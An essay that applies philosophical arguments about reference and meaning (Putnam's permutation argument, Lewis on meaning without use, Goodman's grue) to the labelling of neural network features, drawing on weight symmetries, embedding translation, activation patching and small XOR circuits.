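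Putnam (1980) had already reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Models and Reality*. The Löwenheim–Skolem theorem concerns theories written in first-order logic, the standard notation for "all", "some", "and" and "not". If such a theory can be true at all, it is true on some interpretation whose objects can be numbered one by one. This holds even if the theory implies that there are too many real numbers to count. Putnam applied the point to psychologists who pictured the brain as a computer working in an internal language. The computer's program deals only with what is inside the computer, so he asked how the language's predicates could apply to things outside. The weights of a neural network raise the same question, since they relate activations only to other activations.

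### A unit that computes AND or OR

Relabelling can also change which function a unit computes. Take a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the activation max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub> − 1). Its activation is high only when both inputs are high:

| Inputs | Activation | If high means true | If high means false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | false, false → false | true, true → true |
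| 0, 1 | 0 | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 1, 0 | 0 | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 1, 1 | 1 | true, true → true | false, false → false |

The third column is the truth table for AND, and the fourth is the truth table for OR. This is the permutation argument for a collection of two objects, the truth values, and the permutation swaps them.

In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf discuss an electronic gate of this kind. Its output is between 1.0 and 1.5 volts when both inputs are in that range, and between 0.2 and 0.7 volts otherwise. They trace the idea to the engineer Ralph Slutz, who had a similar example in about 1950. They call a system "multiply specifiable" if different consistent ways of assigning 0 and 1 to its physical states give functions that are not logically equivalent. They conclude that there may be no fact about which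 function such a system computes.

Some functions stay the same when true and false are exchanged. NOT is one of these self-dual functions, since an inverter still reverses its input whichever state counts as true. Any circuit made entirely of self-dual components also computes a self-dual function. Fresco and colleagues don't think every description of a circuit is acceptable, since the record of which voltages follow which is a scientific hypothesis that measurements can refute. The indeterminacy arises when someone assigns truth values to the voltages.

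Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, removes this indeterminacy. Fresco and colleagues report that Shagrir, Sprevak and Bishop appeal to what the system's states represent. Others, including Piccinini and Dewhurst, resist analysing computation in terms of representation, partly because there is no settled theory of representation. Dewhurst identifies the function a gate computes by the particular voltages involved. Fresco and colleagues object that an AND gate running at 0 to 10 volts would then compute a different function from one running at 50 to 100 volts, and that some AND gates and OR gates would compute the same function. They see the indeterminacy as a possible advantage, because a brain could use one structure for several tasks. They think a scientist needs further evidence, such as the properties of neighbouring structures, to claim that a neural structure computes AND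 and not OR.

For an interpretability researcher, this evidence is often available, but it comes from other labels. Suppose the first input is high for green patches and the second for round ones. On the AND reading, a high output means "green and round". Someone who prefers OR must treat the low states as true, so a low first input means "not green", a low second input means "not round", and a low output means "not green or not round". A high output then means that this last statement is false, so the patch is green and round, as on the AND reading, even though the two readings disagree about which function the unit computes. Both readings depend on first settling what the inputs stand for, so using "it computes AND" as independent evidence for the labels is circular.

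### Changing the weights

Interpretability researchers are more familiar with a different kind of multiplicity, in which the weights change but the outputs stay the same. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas describes a network's features as inherently arbitrary, because a complicated but reversible transformation can make them unintelligible without changing what the network does.

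Consider a small network that receives the amount of green, *g*, and the amount of blue, *b*, in a patch. Its first hidden unit passes on *g*, its second passes on *b*, and its output is an unripeness score of 3*g* − 2*b*. For a patch with *g* = 2 and *b* = 1, each of the following networks gives the same score:

| Network | Hidden activations | Output weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1 | 3, −2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
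| Hidden units swapped | 1, 2 | −2, 3 | −2 + 6 = 4 |
| First unit multiplied by 10 | 20, 1 | 0.3, −2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |
| Sum and difference | 3, 1 | 0.5, 2.5 | 1.5 + 2.5 = 4 |

In the last network, the hidden units hold *g* + *b* and *g* − *b*, and the output weights undo the change. In general, if a layer computes *h* = *Wx* and the next computes *y* = *Vh*, one can choose any matrix *A* that has an inverse and write

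$$h' = (AW)x, \qquad y = (VA^{-1})h'$$

The two copies of *A* cancel, so the output is the same for every input.

Swapping and rescaling also work when the hidden units are ReLU units, which replace negative sums with zero, although the rescaling factor must be positive. For example, max(0, 10*z*) is always 10 times max(0, *z*). The sum-and-difference network, however, gives wrong scores with ReLU units. When *g* = 1 and *b* = 2, the correct score is 3 − 4 = −1. But *g* − *b* is −1, which a ReLU unit turns into 0, so the network's score is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Researchers say that a rule like ReLU gives the network a privileged basis, meaning that some aspect of its design favours individual units over mixtures of them. Srinivas thinks it is risky to rely on such accidental structure and recommends constraining models during training so that fewer alternatives are possible.

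These changes move the vehicle, in the first section's sense, and the label can move with it. After the swap, the second hidden unit carries the amount of green. In the sum-and-difference network, the amount of green is half the total of the two activations, since (*g* + *b*) + (*g* − *b*) = 2*g*. A careful interpreter would attach "amount of green" to that direction and still have to ask whether it stands for green. The permutation argument changes only the label, not the weights or the vehicle, so a training method that gave every network a unique set of weights would not answer it.

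In a brain, even tracking the vehicle can be difficult. Mace notes in *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem* that some philosophers treat the contents of neural representations as partly a matter of convenience but insist that the vehicles are real, because scientists find the same patterns of activity again and again. Mace objects that no two brains have exactly the same neurons and connections, so recognising "the same" pattern requires a decision about which similarities count. Neuroscientists make that decision by averaging and ignoring detail, which Mace accepts as good practice but not as proof that the vehicles are real. Weight symmetries don't require such a decision, because algebra gives the exact correspondence between the two networks.

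### Inputs and outputs that stay fixed

A natural reply to the permutation argument is that a network's inputs and outputs cannot be reinterpreted. A classifier receives pixel values and outputs a word, and a language model receives and produces tokens. If the interpretation of these inputs and outputs is fixed, perhaps it also fixes the labels of the features in between.

Holding some objects fixed does restrict the possible permutations. In the example of the berry, the leaf and the cup, if "Berry" must refer to the berry and "Leaf" to the leaf, then "Cup" can only refer to the cup, and only the ordinary interpretation remains. If the world also contained a spoon, a permutation could still swap the cup and the spoon. Any object that a permutation maps to itself keeps all its ordinary properties. So if the blueberry unit's activation has to be about the patch in front of the camera, the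 unit's label can't be about the rest of the photograph. Among the patches held fixed, the label must be true of the same ones as "green" is.

The success is limited, because the fixed points are often not the things that the labels name. Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge feature responds to text, and the tokens that reach the model are fixed as strings of characters. This links the feature to strings such as "Golden Gate", but the bridge itself never enters the network. The link from the string to the bridge depends on what English speakers mean by it, and the permutation argument was originally about human language.

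Quine and Putnam also allowed for fixed edges. Quine held that "There's a rabbit" stays tied to the same stimulation of the senses even if "rabbit" refers to the universe minus a rabbit, because observation fixes the whole sentence and not its parts. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam supposed that every measurable quantity had its correct value at every point in space and time with rational coordinates. An unintended interpretation could match all those values and still make the rest of the theory true. The pixels or tokens at a network's edges can settle a label only if something connects them with particular things in the world.

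### Causation

Causation is the obvious way to choose between the labels. Light from a green berry reached the camera, the camera recorded pixel values, and those values produced the hidden unit's activation. The rest of the photograph played no part in this, so a causal theory of reference gives us a reason to reject the label that mentions it.

Putnam anticipated this reply. He thought that adding the sentence "words refer to what causes their use in the right way" to our theory of the world is "just adding more theory", and we can use a permutation to reinterpret "causes" as easily as "cat". In the three-object example, the berry caused the activation. Under the permutation, "Berry" refers to the leaf, and "caused" refers to a relation that holds between the leaf and the activation. "Berry caused the activation" is therefore still true, and so is the sentence that states the causal theory.

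Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, replied that Putnam misunderstands what a constraint is. Putnam treats the causal constraint as requiring only that the interpretation make a description of the constraint true, which the permuted interpretation does. The causal theorist requires the interpretation to conform to the constraint itself. The word "Berry" has to refer to what actually caused the activation, and the leaf did not cause it, however the word "caused" is interpreted. Lewis noted that Michael Devitt had already made this reply.

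Lewis also explained why the argument can seem impossible to answer. A sceptic can ask what gives the words of any answer their meaning, and every reply uses more words. The person replying may therefore be unable to win the debate even if the constraint they describe does fix reference, including the reference of the words in their description. Lewis blamed the paradox on the assumption that our intentions alone fix what our words refer to. If they did, Putnam would be right, because every constraint would be one more thing that we say or think.

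Lewis's reply seems to me decisive against "just more theory" as an objection to causal constraints in general.

It has even more force for networks. The blueberry classifier has no word for "causes" that anyone could reinterpret, and interpreters write its labels in English. Lewis distinguishes giving a whole language its meaning from adding a few new terms to a language that already has meaning, as when a detective introduces "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders. Labelling is like the detective's task. If English words already refer to definite things, an interpreter can use "causes" in its ordinary sense and check what caused the activation.

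A causal constraint still leaves several candidate labels. The berry, its skin, the reflected light and the camera's sensor all helped to cause the activation. Every green patch that activated the unit before 2030 was also grue, so a list of the causes does not separate those two labels either. One can reply that the patch activated the unit because it was green, not because it was grue, but then one needs an account of which properties can make a difference. Lewis preferred a constraint based on eligibility, which favours natural properties as meanings, to a causal one.

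### Structure

Perhaps the relations between features determine which labels are correct. A network might represent green as closer to blue than to loud, and one could require the labels to reproduce the whole pattern of such relations.

Bertrand Russell held a view of this kind, that through perception we learn the structure of the physical world but not the nature of the things in it. The mathematician M. H. A. Newman objected in 1928 that this would leave us knowing almost nothing. Suppose all we know is that some relation links three things in a chain, the first to the second and the second to the third. If we define a relation as the pairs (berry, leaf) and (leaf, cup), then the berry, the leaf and the cup form such a chain. We can do the same with any other three things. So when we learn that some relation has a given structure, we learn only how many things there are. Lewis credits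 Newman with anticipating Putnam's argument, apart from some mathematical detail.

The objection depends on counting any set of pairs as a relation. If the relation must be a particular one, such as "is heavier than", then it is a matter of fact whether the berry, the leaf and the cup form a chain, and most permutations will not preserve the relation. In a sufficiently irregular structure, the only permutation that does is the one that leaves everything in place. Structure can therefore fix labels if something else has already picked out the relations. One could name the relations individually, but then the account is no longer purely structural. Requiring them to be real relations rather than arbitrary lists of pairs is an appeal to naturalness.

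### Translating between embedding spaces

Recent experiments have shown how much structure different networks share. An embedding model turns texts into vectors, placing texts with similar meanings close together. Two models usually produce incompatible vectors for the same text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a system called vec2vec to translate one model's vectors into another's without using any examples of the same text embedded by both models.

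For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues used two separate sets of a million passages from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. One network converts either model's vectors into a shared space, and from there into the other model's space. Training rewards translations that a second network cannot distinguish from the target model's real vectors. A translation could look realistic and still be wrong, so they also trained the first network to return a vector to its starting point when translating it there and back, and to preserve the relations between pairs of vectors.

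To score the results, they used texts whose vectors they had in both spaces. They translated each vector and ranked 8,192 candidates by how close they were to it, so a perfect translation gives a rank of 1 and guessing gives an average of about 4,096:

| Translation | Correct text ranked first | Average rank | Ranked first without translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 99% | 1.19 | 0% |
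| E5 to GTR | 82% | 2.56 | 0% |
| GTE to E5 | 99% | 5.19 | 100% |
| CLIP to Granite | 72% | 4.46 | not applicable |
| GTE to CLIP | 0% | 3,233 | not applicable |

The first two rows are impressive because those models have different underlying architectures and their original vectors had nothing obvious in common. GTE and E5, by contrast, both derive from BERT, and their vectors were so similar that they could be matched without translation. CLIP, which was trained partly on images, gave mixed results. Among the text models, the average cosine similarity between a translation and the correct vector ranged from 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 means the same direction.

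The method is less reliable on unfamiliar material. On medical records, the share of correct first choices ranged from 1 to 100 per cent, depending on the models. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues chose the best of several attempts. When they removed the requirement to preserve relations between pairs, accuracy for GTE to GTR fell from 91 per cent to zero. A follow-up, *mini-vec2vec* (2025), uses linear transformations for the same task.

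Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, takes such results as evidence that language models have more than rules for relating words to each other. He argues that if the models had only such rules, researchers could not extract bilingual dictionaries from them without paired examples, but researchers can. He concludes that the models have at least "weak" referential semantics, meaning reference to some representation of the world, as distinct from "strong" reference to the world itself.

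Newman's objection does not make the translation results trivial, because Jha and colleagues measured the same relation, similarity between vectors, in both spaces instead of inventing one to suit each. The two structures could have failed to match. Their match is evidence against labelling a group of vectors "cat" in one model and the corresponding group "cherry" in the other.

It does not count against an interpreter who makes the same change in both. Let *F* be the translation, and let *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> give the content of each vector in the first and second models. If the contents agree under translation, they still agree after any permutation π of the contents:

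$$c_2(F(u)) = c_1(u) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi(c_2(F(u))) = \pi(c_1(u))$$

Suppose both models place "cat" vectors close to "dog" vectors, and the permutation π replaces cats with cherries and dogs with hammers. Every vector stays where it was, so the translation works as well as before and the two models still agree. The texts do not rule out the new labels, because π also reinterprets their words.

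The permutation also changes what "alike" means, so cherries and hammers are "alike" in the new sense exactly because cats and dogs are alike in the old one. Someone who rejects the new labels because cherries and hammers are too different to have such close vectors therefore has to hold that the likeness between cats and dogs is real and that the substitute is not.

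## Inputs the network is never given

A permutation of objects gives new meanings to words people use every day, but another kind of deviant language agrees with English on every sentence anyone will ever use and differs only on the rest. Nothing English speakers say or hear is evidence against such a language. Philosophers call the difficulty of ruling out these languages the problem of meaning without use. Interpretability has a version of this problem, because researchers can test a label on only a tiny share of the inputs a network could receive.

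### Truthfulness and trust

The problem began as an objection to Lewis's theory of how use determines meaning, which he set out in "Languages and Language" (1975). He restated the theory in "Meaning Without Use" (1992) before defending it. Lewis treats a language as a function that assigns a truth condition to each of its sentences. English assigns "It is raining" the condition that it is raining. Other functions assign the same sentence other conditions, and the theory has to explain why a population uses one function rather than another.

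Lewis answers that the population has a convention of truthfulness and trust in that language. People are truthful in a language *L* if they avoid uttering sentences of *L* that are not true in *L*, and trusting in *L* if they expect others to be truthful in it. A convention is a regularity that people keep up partly because they expect others to do so. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the belief that everyone else is truthful and trusting in *L* gives each person a reason to be so too. Someone who wants to warn a neighbour about rain says "It is raining" because the neighbour will understand it that way, and the neighbour understands it that way because people generally say it when it is raining.

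### Sentences that nobody will use

Almost all English sentences go unused. *On Meaning Without Use* (Keiser 2021) gives an example that begins "I know someone who knows someone who knows someone" and can be extended indefinitely. Let *L*<sub>1</sub> be English, and let *L*<sub>2</sub> be a language that matches English on every sentence that anyone utters or expects to hear, but assigns arbitrary meanings to the rest. Since nobody utters the unused sentences, nobody utters them falsely in either language. English speakers are therefore as truthful and trusting in *L*<sub>2</sub> as in *L*<sub>1</sub>. Stephen Schiffer raised this objection in conversation with Lewis.

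Lewis first responded by making trust a matter of degree. On the revised definition, a listener trusts in *L* with respect to a sentence *S* to the extent that the following ratio is greater than one:

$$\frac{P(\text{someone utters } S \mid S \text{ is true in } L)}{P(\text{someone utters } S \mid S \text{ is false in } L)}$$

Suppose a listener thinks the chance of hearing "It is raining" in the next hour is 1 in 100 if it is raining and 1 in 10,000 if it is not, a ratio of 100. For an unused sentence, both probabilities are tiny, but their ratio could still be well above one for the sentence's English meaning and not for its meaning in *L*<sub>2</sub>.

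John Hawthorne objected in 1990 that the probability of hearing some very long sentences is exactly zero, which leaves the ratio undefined. Lewis disagreed because he thought a million-word sentence was less likely than a thousand-word one, which could not be so if both had a probability of zero. But he had come to think that his definition failed for a different reason. Someone who heard an enormously long sentence, with clauses inside clauses and constant references to "the latter" and "the aforementioned", would suspect the speaker of filibustering or trying to win a bet, and would not take the sentence as a sincere report. Whether the sentence was true would make almost no difference to the chance of hearing it, so the ratio would be close to one in English as well as in *L*<sub>2</sub>.

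### Straight and bent grammars

Lewis then adopted extrapolation, which he called the obvious solution. Use fixes the meanings of the sentences people use. Those meanings determine the rules of grammar, which determine the meanings of all the other sentences.

Lewis and Hawthorne had both avoided this solution because of Goodman's and Kripke's puzzles. Many grammars give the right meaning to every sentence in use but differ on other sentences, just as plus and quus agree on every sum that a person has done. Lewis's example adds one rule to an ordinary grammar of English: any expression with more than forty occurrences of "cabbage" is a sentence meaning that God is great. He calls such grammars "bent" and the kind a linguist would propose "straight". He argues that everyone can tell the two apart, and that extrapolating is simply continuing to use the same straight rules. He hopes that all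 straight grammars that agree on the sentences in use also agree on the rest, but admits that this isn't guaranteed.

Extrapolation does not require the population to have one grammar of its own. If every straight grammar that fits the used sentences gives the same meanings to the unused ones, it does not matter which of them anyone picks. This resolves an apparent conflict between the solution and two of Lewis's earlier claims. The blog post *i before e lewis language and languages* (2012) quotes both from his 1975 paper. Lewis claimed that a language does not determine a unique grammar, and that he knew of no promising way to make objective sense of the idea that a population uses one grammar rather than another that generates the same language.

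Schiffer asked what would follow if neuroscientists found a bent grammar, such as the cabbage rule, written into everyone's neurons. Lewis thought that straight extrapolation would still give the correct meanings. He wrote in a footnote that otherwise anyone who said what an unused sentence meant would be speculating about the hidden workings of the brain, which seemed wrong to him.

### Does a language have an unused part?

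Hawthorne also described two people who speak languages *A* and *B*. The languages agree on every sentence short enough for either person to utter and disagree on longer ones. The two would converse without difficulty. According to Keiser, Hawthorne concluded that conventions alone cannot settle which language a person speaks.

Keiser draws the opposite conclusion. If a theory of shared language is meant to explain how people communicate, the best candidate for these two people's language is the part that *A* and *B* have in common. Sentences that neither person could ever use explain nothing about their conversations, so there is no reason to include them in the language.

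Keiser thinks philosophers believe in the unused part of a language because they assume that each language has a unique grammar, and she considers three views of what a grammar is. If it is the simplest pattern in the sentences people use, then use indirectly determines the meanings of the unused sentences, as Lewis said. If it is a set of conventional rules for combining words, then convention determines them. The third view, associated with Noam Chomsky, is that a grammar is a set of rules in each speaker's mind, which may be partly innate. Keiser replies that such rules explain which sentences a speaker is able to produce and understand, and she already counts all of those as used. She adds that communication does not require people to have the same internal rules, since creatures with enough memory could learn the whole list of sentences by heart.

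Keiser's proposal avoids choosing between straight and bent extensions of a language by not extending it at all, but it does not avoid the choice everywhere. If human abilities are finite, a grammar that matched them exactly would need a rule capping sentence length. Keiser calls such a grammar gerrymandered and says a more elegant one would leave out the cap. She accepts that preferring the elegant grammar means extrapolating again, and so preferring some rules over others.

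Interpreters of neural networks would lose more than linguists by declining to assign meanings beyond observed use. An interpreter could safely say that a feature stands for deception on inputs like those tested so far and for nothing on any others. But developers who monitor a "deception" feature want it to work in situations that nobody has tested.

### Counting the prompts

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive

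$$50{,}000^{100} \approx 10^{470}$$

different prompts of exactly 100 tokens. If a billion computers had each run a billion prompts per second for 14 billion years, they would have covered about 4 × 10<sup>35</sup> of them. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but leaving out the gibberish does not bring the number within reach. If only ten tokens could sensibly come next at each point, there would still be 10<sup>100</sup> prompts.

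The number of untested prompts is not in itself a reason to distrust a label. If a label correctly predicts a feature's activity on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, one can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about 3 in 1,000 prompts from the same source, however many prompts there are. Random testing can therefore rule out rival labels that often make different predictions, but it is little use against rivals that differ only on rare prompts or on prompts from a different source.

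Lewis's cabbage rule provides a rival of this kind. Templeton and colleagues found a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. If nobody has tested it on a prompt that contains "cabbage" more than forty times, the bent label is "the Golden Gate Bridge in prompts with up to forty occurrences of 'cabbage', and the Eiffel Tower in all others". If "cabbage" is a single token, this label and "the Golden Gate Bridge" disagree about roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>305</sup> of the possible 100-token prompts. Yet 100 tokens chosen at random have only about a 1 in 10<sup>164</sup> chance of forming one of those prompts, and ordinary text is hardly more likely to contain one.

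### Running the network anyway

A researcher can test such a prompt by writing "cabbage" forty-one times, adding a sentence about the Golden Gate Bridge and running the model, but nobody can test a population on a million-word sentence in this way. The network's weights determine how active the feature will be on every prompt within the model's length limit, whether or not anyone runs it. A network therefore has no unused inputs in the sense that troubled Lewis, where the facts about use run out.

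This is an advantage because the researcher can reject the bent label as a description of when the feature is active if the feature is active on the sentence about the bridge and inactive on a similar one about the Eiffel Tower. The experiment matters because earlier tokens in a language model can affect the activations at later ones, so the wiring alone does not rule out a sensitivity to cabbages. In the blueberry classifier, the wiring did rule out a sensitivity to dates, because no date could reach the hidden unit.

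However, the interpreter may be using the bent label to describe what the feature represents. The feature would then represent the Eiffel Tower in the cabbage prompt, and its response to the bridge would be an error. As with "grue", further runs cannot refute this without a standard for what counts as an error.

Lewis's point about the bewildered listener suggests another difficulty. One can calculate a similar ratio for a feature:

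$$\frac{P(\text{the feature is active} \mid \text{the prompt mentions the bridge})}{P(\text{the feature is active} \mid \text{the prompt does not mention it})}$$

On ordinary text this ratio is high for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Among prompts made mostly of the word "cabbage", the ratio might fall to one, because the feature responds to the repetition or stops responding. The same activations could then be described by saying that the feature still stands for the bridge but has become unreliable, that it stands for nothing in such prompts, or that it stands for something else there. Lewis met the equivalent difficulty with long sentences, and he extrapolated their meanings from ordinary sentences instead of trying to infer them from what people would do with the long ones.

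An interpreter could do the same by using ordinary prompts to settle a feature's content, extending that content to other inputs by a straight rule, and counting departures from the rule as errors. The network could then make mistakes on strange inputs, as a good account of content should allow. But this approach would conflict with another reasonable policy, which is to follow whatever rule the network's weights implement.

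The conflict matters in practice because some features do follow bent rules. For example, SAE feature 6510 responds to words starting with S but not to "short". Its inactivity on "short" is a mistake under straight extrapolation but correct under the rule in the SAE's weights. Schiffer's question about the bent grammar in the brain arises here too, and in this case the bent rule is known to exist. Lewis set the brain aside because its workings are hidden, but that reason is much weaker for a network, since a researcher can read every weight.

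### Is a compositional rule enough?

To extrapolate, an interpreter has to tell straight rules from bent ones. Perhaps the interpreter can do this without a theory of natural properties, by requiring only that rules be compositional. A compositional rule determines the meaning of a whole from the meanings of its parts and how they fit together.

Lewis uses an example in a footnote to show how this requirement can decide between interpretations. In the example, everyone in a population believes that God knows everything. On one interpretation, a sentence of theirs means that Max likes cookies, and on another it means that God knows that Max likes cookies. These people see almost no chance of one being true without the other, so their use of the sentence fits both interpretations about equally well. But the sentence has words for Max, liking and cookies, and none for God or knowing, so only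 the first meaning can be built from its words.

The same test applies to features. Suppose a researcher traces the inputs to the Golden Gate Bridge feature back to features labelled "San Francisco", "bridge" and "famous landmark", and finds that none of them responds to how often "cabbage" occurs. A compositional rule would build the bridge feature's label from these labels, so the result would contain no exception about cabbages. Tracing the inputs therefore rules out the bent label even as a description of content, which running more prompts could not do.

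Deriving a feature's label from the features that contribute to it works only if their labels are already settled. An interpreter could change those labels too, so that "San Francisco" means San Francisco in ordinary prompts and Paris in prompts full of cabbages. A label for the bridge feature that changes in the same way would then follow from the labels of its parts. Tracing the features back to the tokens does not prevent this, because the tokens are fixed only as strings, and the interpreter can make the string "San Francisco" refer to different cities in different prompts.

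"Grue" is a simpler example of the same limitation. A language in which "green" means grue can combine its words by the same rules as English, because only the meaning of one word differs. Keiser's proposal does not help here, since people do use the sentence "All emeralds are green". The hidden unit of the blueberry classifier presents the same difficulty, because its label is basic and not built from the labels of simpler parts.

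Compositionality also leaves open which ways of combining parts are allowed. Suppose "joining" is the ordinary operation of combining phrases, and "joyning" is an operation that gives the same result for expressions with up to forty occurrences of "cabbage" but gives the meaning that God is great for expressions with more. A grammar stated in terms of joyning has no additional rule about "cabbage". To someone who learned "joyning" first, the ordinary grammar would be the one with an exception, as with "grue" and "green", so requiring simple operations does not settle which operations are allowed.

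Lewis argued that if we need the distinction between straight and bent rules to explain what gives our words their meaning, it would be circular to define a straight rule as one that has a short and simple statement in our language.

The objection is less serious for someone labelling a network. English words already have meanings, so an interpreter can define a straight label as one with a short English description without circularity. But a feature's content would then depend on the interpreter's language. An interpreter who grew up with "grue" and "joyning" would assign different contents to the same network, with equal justification. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about what the feature stands for needs a reason to prefer one vocabulary to the other.

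Lewis was willing to accept a basic distinction between straight and bent, and cited his work on natural properties as one source for it. His eligibility constraint, which *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* dates to the early 1980s, would favour green over grue as the meaning of a word. Extending the constraint to grammar would mean treating joining as a more natural operation than joyning.

*The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that the distinction Lewis needed concerns reasonable belief. Someone who has seen many emeralds, all of them green, has enough evidence to believe that all emeralds are green, but would need more to believe that they are all grue. A charitable interpreter therefore credits the person with the belief about green, and the meaning of the word "green" follows from what its speakers believe. This explanation does not require green to be especially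 natural in the metaphysical sense. Colours are not, since sharing a colour makes for little objective similarity and colours have no central place in the laws of nature.

The explanation is difficult to apply to the blueberry classifier because it depends on what a thinker with certain evidence could reasonably believe, and a hidden unit does not weigh evidence or form beliefs. An interpreter who wanted to use the same preference would have to apply it directly to the choice between the labels "green" and "grue". Naturalness would then have a more direct role than it has, on this reading, in Lewis's own theory.

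## What interventions on the network can exclude

Running more inputs through a network shows when a feature is active, but not what the network does with that activity. Researchers can find this out by intervening, or setting an activation by hand, as Templeton and colleagues did with the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Interventions refute some labels that fit every recorded activation, which gives some reason to hope that they would refute "grue" too.

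### Swapping activations between inputs

Turning a feature up to an arbitrary strength can put a network into a state that no input would produce. Researchers often prefer activation patching, also called an interchange intervention, which copies in an activation that another input did produce. The researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records an activation. The researcher then runs the network on a second input, the base, replaces the corresponding activation with the recorded one, and lets the computation continue.

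Causal abstraction uses these swaps to test a hypothesis about how a network works. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, propose it as an account of what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. The test has four steps:

1. Propose an algorithm with at least one intermediate variable.
2. Choose an alignment map, which is a function that matches the network's activations to the algorithm's variables.
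3. Swap an activation between two inputs in the network, and swap the matching variable between the same two inputs in the algorithm.
4. Check whether the network and the algorithm now give the same output, and repeat for many pairs of inputs.

For the blueberry classifier, the proposed algorithm might be "Is the patch green? If so, print 'unripe'. If not, print 'ripe'." The alignment map pairs a high activation of the hidden unit with "yes" and a low one with "no". Suppose the base input is a blue patch and the source input is a green one. The swap changes the algorithm's answer from "no" to "yes", so the output should be "unripe". In the network, the swap replaces a low activation with a high one, and the classifier prints "unripe", as the algorithm predicts.

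Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps on which the two outputs agree:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\left[N_{s\to b} = A_{s\to b}\right]$$

Here *P* is the set of base and source pairs, *N* is the network's output after the swap and *A* is the algorithm's. The "green" algorithm has an IIA of 1.

An alignment map can match one variable to several units. In an example from Geiger and colleagues, two hidden units compute max(0, *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) and max(0, *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>). Both are zero if the inputs are equal, and only one is zero if they differ, so the variable "are the first two inputs equal?" matches the pair, with equal activations meaning "yes". The researcher has to specify such matches because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement under interventions does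 not by itself show where a network represents each variable.

### Properties that a network encodes but does not use

Suppose the blueberry classifier has a second hidden unit that is high for bright patches and has no connection to the output, and that all the green patches are bright and all the blue ones are dark. It would be false that the classifier uses the second unit to call bright patches unripe, but this explanation would fit every recorded activation and output. A probe trained on the unit would also detect brightness perfectly.

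Copying the second unit's activation from a bright green patch into a dark blue one refutes the proposal, because the proposed algorithm should then print "unripe" but the classifier still prints "ripe". With 600 green patches and 400 blue ones, a randomly chosen base and source differ in colour 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48 per cent of the time. The proposal fails on those pairs and succeeds on the rest, so its IIA is 0.52. Even a hypothesis about a unit that does nothing can be right more than half the time, so an IIA needs a baseline.

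In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a similar case in which a neuron is added to a language model. The neuron records whether the subject of a sentence is masculine or feminine but has no outgoing connections, so the enlarged model behaves exactly like the original. They distinguish a feature's input side (how its value depends on the input) from its output side (how the output depends on its value). Probing cannot reveal that the added neuron has only an input side, but setting its value by hand can.

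### Green and grue under intervention

The same method does not distinguish "green" from "grue". Suppose a researcher copies a high activation from a green patch into a run on a blue one. An interpreter who prefers "green" will say that this made the classifier represent the blue patch as green, while one who prefers "grue" will say that it made the classifier represent the patch as grue. Both are describing the same change to the same number, and both expect the classifier to print "unripe".

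They disagree only about whether the resulting activation is correct:

| Blue patch first examined in | Output after the swap | If high activation means "green" | If high activation means "grue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | "unripe" | wrong | wrong |
| 2031 | "unripe" | wrong | right |

In 2031, the intervention introduces an error on one label and corrects an error on the other. No measurement of the network would differ.

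A researcher could also intervene on the patch instead of the network. Repainting a green patch blue lowers the activation. Leaving a green patch unexamined until 2031 changes whether it is grue, but the activation will be as high as it would have been in 2027. The activation therefore seems to depend on whether the patch is green, not on whether it is grue.

This comparison holds the colour fixed while the date changes, but one could instead hold grueness fixed. A grue patch is green if first examined in 2027 and blue if first examined in 2031, so the activation would change with the date. Colour alone is still enough to predict the activation, whereas grueness has to be combined with the date. That is a good reason to say that the unit responds to green, but concluding that it stands for green also requires assuming that a unit stands for whatever best predicts its activity. On that assumption,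 as with the rule of choosing the label with the fewest errors, a unit could never misrepresent its input.

### Rival explanations of one small network

Interventions also leave open some questions about the algorithm itself. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks to compute logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. Their first example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough that they could check every part.

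They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they looked for circuits (subsets of its units and connections) that still computed XOR without error with everything else removed. They then assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each unit in a circuit and kept the assignments consistent with the activations. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for units that matched its intermediate steps with an IIA of 1.

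| What they tested | Criterion | What passed |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits within the network | Computes XOR without error | 85 circuits |
| Logic gates assigned to a circuit's units | Consistent with the activations | 45,543 assignments, about 536 per circuit |
| Two proposed algorithms | IIA of 1 | Both, with 159 mappings between them |

Some of these rivals arise because an interpreter has to choose which activations count as "false" and which as "true". A second network of the same size had 59 perfect circuits, one of which had 24 acceptable assignments of gates. In that circuit, the activation of one unit is lowest when both inputs are true, higher when one is true and highest when neither is. The unit computes "not both" if the boundary between false and true is set at −0.003, and "neither" if it is set at 0.321. The two boundaries lead to different accounts of the later units, but the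 circuit computes XOR under both.

Méloux and colleagues also tested 56 formulas for XOR on the same network by their IIA, and four passed. Two of these use the same pair of units, which stand for "not both" and "at least one" in one formula and for "both" and "neither" in the other. I would count these as one explanation in two notations, since they differ only in which state of each unit counts as true. The totals therefore probably overstate the disagreement. But some of the other rivals differ in more than notation. For example, "at least one" can be matched to either of two units, and swapping either unit's value gives the predicted outputs.

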